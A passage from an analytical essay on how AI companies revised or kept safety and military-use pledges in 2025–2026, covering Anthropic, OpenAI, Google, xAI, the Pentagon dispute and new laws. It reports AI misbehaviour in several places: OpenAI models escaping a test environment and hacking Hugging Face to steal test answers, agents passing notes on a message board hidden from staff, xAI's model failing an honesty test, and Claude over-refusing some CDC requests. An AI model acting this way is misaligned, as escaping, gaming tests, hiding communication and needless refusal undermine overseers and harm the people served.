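Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require a pause. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Any company is free to do that, so the sentence states an intention, not an obligation. Another revision that month was more substantial because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for the deadliest weapons.

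Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, rewrote the AI research threshold. A model now reaches it if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed is a demanding test because progress compounds. If improvements in computing and methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, progress at double speed would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

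These revisions could have made the threshold almost impossible to reach, but Anthropic announced within months that it had been met. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the AI research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had said the day before that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

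At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" and moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). He also asked Congress to pass laws limiting the speed of AI development.

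The delay resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, but the company presented it as voluntary rather than required by its policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies must slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. If the news caused the rise, a short delay may hurt a leading AI company less than was assumed in the argument for dropping the promise. Anthropic had not changed the policy by 2 December, when it still listed version 3.4 as current.

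### Broken promise, permitted exit or honest correction

Anthropic arguably broke its public promise to pause if its safeguards lagged, which its employees had defended as a real constraint. Rewriting a pledge so that it no longer binds is defection, even if the firm never violates the old wording. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the AI research threshold. The definition of that threshold had changed in the meantime, so the old policy might not have forced a pause in November 2026, but a pause was no longer a remote possibility when Anthropic removed the requirement.

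Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy always contained two exits. The competitor clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a threshold, but Anthropic did not use it and conceded that this had not happened. Instead, it used its general power to amend the policy, which it had always described as open to revision. The board approved the change and the company published it, so Anthropic followed its own procedure. This rebuts the charge of a secret breach but does little to answer people who relied on the promise. A power to amend is normal in a document that a company expects to improve, but if it extends to the central promise, the company was only ever describing its current intentions.

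The facts also considerably support the view that this was an honest correction. Anthropic announced the change before it needed to, explained it at length and admitted that the old policy gave it bad incentives. It kept its existing safeguards. Its new reports have given outsiders a chance to dispute its claims, as METR did in November. Members of Responsible Care who did nothing gave the public no such chance. However, the revisions of March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026 all made the policy less demanding, and the last came after a year of internal discussion.

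The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic both made an honest correction and broke a promise. It had good reasons to doubt that pausing alone would make the world safer, and it was right to admit that it no longer intended to pause alone. But it had also gained recruits and goodwill from the promise, which it gave up as the sacrifices needed to keep it drew closer. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic stood up for its beliefs in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the dispute leads him to put more faith in a stand that a company takes now than in its promise to take one later.

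Later revisions have not made the policy harder to change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now order an outside review of a Risk Report, but the board can change the policy without the trust's consent as long as it consults the trust first.

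## Safety rules at OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the laws built on them

Anthropic changed its promise to pause before it ever had to pause. OpenAI, Google and xAI were instead accused of releasing models without following the safety frameworks they had at the time. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, made this accusation against all three, and its account appears in Model Republic. The group is a party to these disputes, but much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

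### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of risk. The framework requires safeguards "against misalignment" before OpenAI makes wide internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, rather than against a criminal who misuses it.

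OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), gave the model OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests. The company added protections against misuse. It also monitored its staff's use of the model, but conceded that this monitoring did not work in real time and would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

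OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI a little support. Its entry on cybersecurity uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. The framework also allowed OpenAI to make its argument in a safeguards report, by showing that the model could not act autonomously. That would have required evidence, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

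OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability because it could not rule out the danger, but it assumed the model had little autonomy even though it could not confidently rule out more. US government testers had seen the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This does not show that the model could plan and carry out an attack alone, but it makes the assumption of little autonomy harder to defend.

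*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

The competitor clause OpenAI added in April 2025 is more carefully drafted. If another developer releases or builds a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" this, whereas version 2 of Anthropic's policy also covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it makes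 OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of the least careful company.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. OpenAI can therefore follow every step without having committed itself to much.

### Google and Deep Think

In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model covered by Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), had scored 31.1 percent.

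The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also carried out further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which "significantly outperforms Gemini 3 Pro" according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

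That suspicion is based on timing and test scores, and it contradicts what Google said. But Google's first answer would be a weak defence even if it were accurate, because the rule depends on how much performance rises, not on which underlying model is used. Some of the increase may have come from longer reasoning, but that would also help someone seeking assistance with a weapon.

Google's second answer is better because the rule requires evaluations and the company says it did some. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether they covered the dangers in the framework, such as hacking and biological weapons, or only ordinary product safety. Google revised the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, considers it an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability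 to outsiders.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. xAI (2025) followed it with a fuller version on 20 August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. This version contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things that it otherwise treats as false.

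Six days later, xAI reported a rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. xAI did not consider the result a serious concern, reasoning in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse and that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from that period, notes that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its rule. The Midas Project objects that a coding model acts on its own inside computer systems, so the danger of losing control of it is arguably greater than with a chatbot.

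xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Model Republic calls this an honesty rate, but it must mean dishonesty, since it places the model just inside the limit. The score could reflect a real improvement, luck or training aimed at the test. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50 percent by about 1.6 points, so a result of 49 would hardly distinguish a model that met the limit from one that missed it.

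The limit was also a poor measure of danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and a company could satisfy the rule with a model that lied 49 percent of the time. But a numerical limit made the breach obvious, because 71.9 is above 50. Outsiders had argued for weeks about what OpenAI's table meant and which model Google was running. In terms of the repeated-game condition, xAI was almost certain to be detected, so its breach suggests that it expected to lose little by being caught.

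### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI provides the main evidence on the other side. In July 2026, two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI then slowed its development, as the following timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
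| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a different model, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the two-week pause. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back larger runs for longer, but does not say when that hold began. Both came before the formal Critical rating. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before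 paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much. Experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the hack at between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delaying training. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, using roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. If staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

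The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI was pausing only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. That is compatible with the framework if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards for the other activities, and OpenAI itself decides what is adequate. OpenAI also acted while the rating was still uncertain, whereas xAI did less about a test result that was plainly over the limit.

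Critics think the pledge should have taken effect earlier. Several argued in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, that the models behind the July hack already met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but conceded that the definition was open to dispute. The definition refers to exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

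The hack also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models involved had reportedly worked alone for days, so they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had treated in February as the missing condition. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that staff did not know about. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. The disputed safeguards were meant for this kind of danger, though nobody has shown that they would have prevented the hack.

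The pause is still better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. Earlier in the year OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing development on terms that required its rivals to stop too, yet in August it slowed down alone. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided in September not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. But both delays were short, and the first followed a public disaster. A second escape would have been very expensive for OpenAI, so slowing down was partly in its commercial interest. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

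### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compared nine companies on 37 indicators, and seven outside reviewers graded them. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic earned a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

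The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers run and modify their models. The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, so someone less worried about these risks might grade the companies quite differently. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

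The index collected evidence only until 3 June, so it could record that OpenAI's written commitment had become weaker, but not that the company paused some of its training two months later. Its recommendations for OpenAI are still relevant. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove its leaders' power to overrule the internal safety group that advises them on these decisions.

### What the laws require

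California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

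European law has required developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a framework since August 2025. A code of practice sets out the details for companies that choose to sign it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large could change a company's decision about a release, while California's would matter mainly for the accompanying publicity and investigation.

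Neither kind of fine applies to a company for rewriting its safety plan. In Nolan's February article, Johnston complains that SB 53 sets a very low bar, because each company picks its own plan and may revise it, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex by adding its condition about autonomy to the framework before the release. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise quietly but leaves a company largely free to withdraw it openly. Several platforms responded to the same incentives under the EU disinformation code by dropping commitments before audits began.

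SB 53 also has no independent check on whether a company followed its framework, so a violation is most likely to come to light when the company's own publications reveal it, as OpenAI's safety report did in February. Critics therefore have less evidence for judging a company that explains less.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic found another way to limit its legal duties. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy the law. Model Republic describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for each tier. The main policy remained voluntary and still contained the promise to pause. When Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, it was changing a document it had not offered to California as its legal framework.

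OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI 2026). It said that its Preparedness Framework also covered practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". In February, the Midas Project could argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework meant breaking the law. In a similar dispute now, critics might first have to show that the disputed rule also appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework.

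xAI kept a single document. xAI reissued its framework on 31 December 2025 with a statement that it complied with California's law, and xAI (2026) published another version the following June that used terms from the EU's code. Keeping one document exposes more of a company's promises to enforcement, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal document can reasonably be defended. If publishing an ambition made it a legal duty, cautious lawyers would remove the ambitions. Canadian chemical companies had balked at their industry's statement of principles for much the same reason. A separate voluntary policy lets a company try stricter rules and correct them when they turn out badly. But the public should then treat only the legal document as binding, and companies have tended to draw attention to the voluntary policy.

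Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends SB 53's light touch by arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best safeguards. Model Republic largely accepts this but argues that the companies shouldn't set the standards either. It points to American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a company could still choose how to meet a standard, but it could not lower the standard when a valuable model failed to meet it.

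## AI companies' limits on military use

Safety frameworks cover when a company may build or release a model. AI companies have also promised to limit what customers do with their models, particularly in war. Google, OpenAI and Meta each loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic kept two of its limits in February 2026, although the US government had threatened to punish it for doing so.

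### Google's promise on weapons

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Many of Google's staff learned of its role only in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

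The promise cost Google little at the time. Employees reportedly predicted in internal emails that Maven would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year, which was less than 0.2 percent of the parent company's 2018 revenue. Google could replace that revenue much more easily than it could replace its engineers. The promise also allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. It may have cost Google more that October, when the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

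Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not exclude weapons.

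These reasons explain why Google wanted more military work, but the old principles had already allowed much of it. Google had made the promise to satisfy its staff and kept it for almost seven years. By the time it dropped the promise, military AI was worth more and the staff had lost much of their power to punish a breach. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and layoffs across the industry had made engineers easier to replace.

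### OpenAI and Meta

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI removed that ban but kept a rule against using its tools to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said the old wording had left unclear whether it could do beneficial work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency with cybersecurity. In December 2024, it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon, so OpenAI had to read its remaining rule narrowly within a year of rewriting its policy.

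Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Anyone can download Llama, and Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older version. The ban had therefore restrained only those who chose to obey it, which gave Meta a better argument for loosening its limits than Google or OpenAI had.

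By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

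Anthropic limited the use of Claude in autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. For its limit on surveillance, it argued that AI enables forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The immediate dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide how the military could use AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract permit "any lawful use", and he told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a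 veto over his department.

Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met on 24 February, the day Anthropic published a safety policy that no longer included its promise to pause development. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and to stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential.

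Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He cited a law that Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. As of September 2026, no other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

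OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its technology for all lawful purposes. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not neutral, having just lost a customer to OpenAI, but his objection rests on the right test, which is whether a contract that permits every lawful use also forbids something the law allows. If it doesn't, it adds no protection.

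By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Two designations, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful, but her ruling did not end the dispute. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The table shows where each case stands.

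| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Lin cancelled this designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The second designation remains in force |
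| Next step | The government's appeal against an earlier injunction was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In a memo, the Pentagon justified the designation partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other conduct contradicted its claim that Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not that it could go this far to punish a critic.

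The appeals court majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had earlier argued along similar lines for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

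The evidence in Lin's case weakens this argument. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. A model can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon uses a special version with fewer restrictions and tests each new model before using it.

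Legal commentators have mostly focused on what Congress meant. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Seventeen former officials from both parties have supported a rehearing, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November 2026.

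### What refusal cost

The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so losing the contract would have cost it less than 1 percent of that revenue.

The designation threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss would be about a fifth of its annual revenue at the February rate. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of continuing to work with it.

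Anthropic had an incentive to estimate its losses high, because a company seeking an emergency order has to show that it faces serious harm. Lin also blocked the measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them. In April, the judges in Washington described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Reuters reported in September that Anthropic put its lost business in the billions, but neither court case has produced a reliable total. The actual loss is probably well above the value of the contract and below what Anthropic feared in March.

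The two rulings also imply different consequences for keeping the promise. If Lin is right, Anthropic would have lost only the Pentagon's business by refusing, and its public criticism led to the other losses. If the majority in Washington is right, the refusal was reason enough for the designation, and a company that quietly kept the same limits would have risked the same designation.

### What refusal gained

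Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the ban. But most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, so new users of a free app would have replaced little of what it stood to lose.

Anthropic also gained allies among people it might want to hire. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. One of them explained his decision in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026), calling the dispute one of the more important stories in the world. Microsoft filed its own brief against the designation, as did several trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment. This support suggests that the refusal helped Anthropic's reputation in its industry, but no public figures show whether it recruited or kept more staff as a result.

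The quality of Anthropic's models limited the damage. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House that month, and news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Hegseth remained hostile, and wrote in a June post quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". If Anthropic's product had been ordinary, fewer officials would probably have kept working with the company after the president banned it.

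### The military work Anthropic had accepted

Some critics say Anthropic had already accepted so much military work that its two limits were a small sacrifice. The military began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The surveillance limit protected only Americans. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. After its victory in August, the company said it was still focused on working with the government on national security, Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*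 (2026).

The limits were also less absolute than they appeared in the public argument. Michael told the court that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. He described this as a demand for a role in military decisions, but it also implies that Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions. Because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, it probably would not have known if the Pentagon had ignored the limits.

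Given Anthropic's record, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker than the charge that its limits did little. The company had never promised to stay out of war, so its earlier military work broke no pledge. But the limits covered little of what the Pentagon did with Claude, and they depended on the Pentagon's honesty.

### Why this limit held

Anthropic refused to give up its two limits in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. The small size of the contract cannot fully explain the refusal, because Hegseth had told the company it would lose much more than the contract if it refused. Governments had threatened distillers and cigarette makers with new laws if they did not restrain themselves, but this government punished a company for its restraint. In the repeated-game condition, such punishment lowers the profit from keeping a promise and so makes breaking it more attractive.

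Even so, a pause would have cost Anthropic more. Under the limits, it could still sell Claude for every other purpose and keep developing new models. Losing a fifth of its revenue would have been painful, but a long pause could have made its products obsolete and put nearly all its revenue at risk. The limits were also narrow, which helps explain why Anthropic kept them when Google gave up a promise that covered every kind of weapon. But companies can break narrow promises too. xAI's limit on lying applied to a score on a single test, and xAI exceeded it within a week.

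Clear wording seems to have mattered less. People can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, whereas xAI's limit was a number. Agreeing to the Pentagon's demand would have made a breach obvious, because Anthropic would have had to sign a contract permitting the two uses it had refused. But Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy with its reasons.

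Staff support may have helped Anthropic keep its limits, but there is little direct evidence. The company told the court that removing them would "contradict our deeply held values", and people who had joined for its safety mission might have left. Yet the promise to pause had also attracted recruits, and some of them defended the decision to drop it. Employees probably protect a promise only while they still believe in it. Even then they need enough bargaining power, which Google's staff had in 2018 but seem to have lost by 2025.

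Amodei had been defending the limits in private emails since December, so the public confrontation cannot explain Anthropic's original refusal. The confrontation probably made retreat harder, because giving in to a public threat on 27 February would have made people trust Anthropic's other promises less. But the contract talks continued into March, and a deal might have softened the limits without openly abandoning them.

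The two promises also depended on competitors in different ways. Anthropic had argued that pausing alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on, and a pause meant to make the whole world safer does largely fail if others continue. A limit on use keeps a company's own product out of certain acts, which Anthropic could do alone even though its rivals were also willing to work for the Pentagon. Amodei had even offered to help the department move to another supplier. OpenAI's contract therefore gave Anthropic no reason to think its refusal had failed, though the refusal gave little protection to people the military might watch or attack.

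Google treated competition as a reason to help democratic governments with national security, which made staying out of weapons work look irresponsible. Anthropic could come to a similar view of autonomous weapons. It objects to them partly because it considers Claude still too unreliable, so if it later judges a model reliable enough, it could drop that limit without contradicting itself. A reliable model would also be worth more to the Pentagon. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would be harder to withdraw, because a more capable model would make the surveillance more effective.

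## Pledges AI companies made to governments

Anthropic kept its limits on military use against its own government's wishes. AI companies have also made promises that governments announced as achievements. A government that publicly accepts a promise has some reason to check whether companies keep it, but the White House set up no way to check the first large set of AI commitments.

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration said it would follow up with an executive order and seek legislation. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

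The table summarises the commitments. The last column gives the number of yes-or-no indicators that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later used to score each commitment.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models before release, partly with independent experts | 3 |
| Sharing information | Tell other companies, governments and researchers about risks | 4 |
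| Protecting model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and guard against insiders | 3 |
| Outside reports of flaws | Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made something | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses | 7 |
| Research on social risks | Study dangers such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
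| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 |

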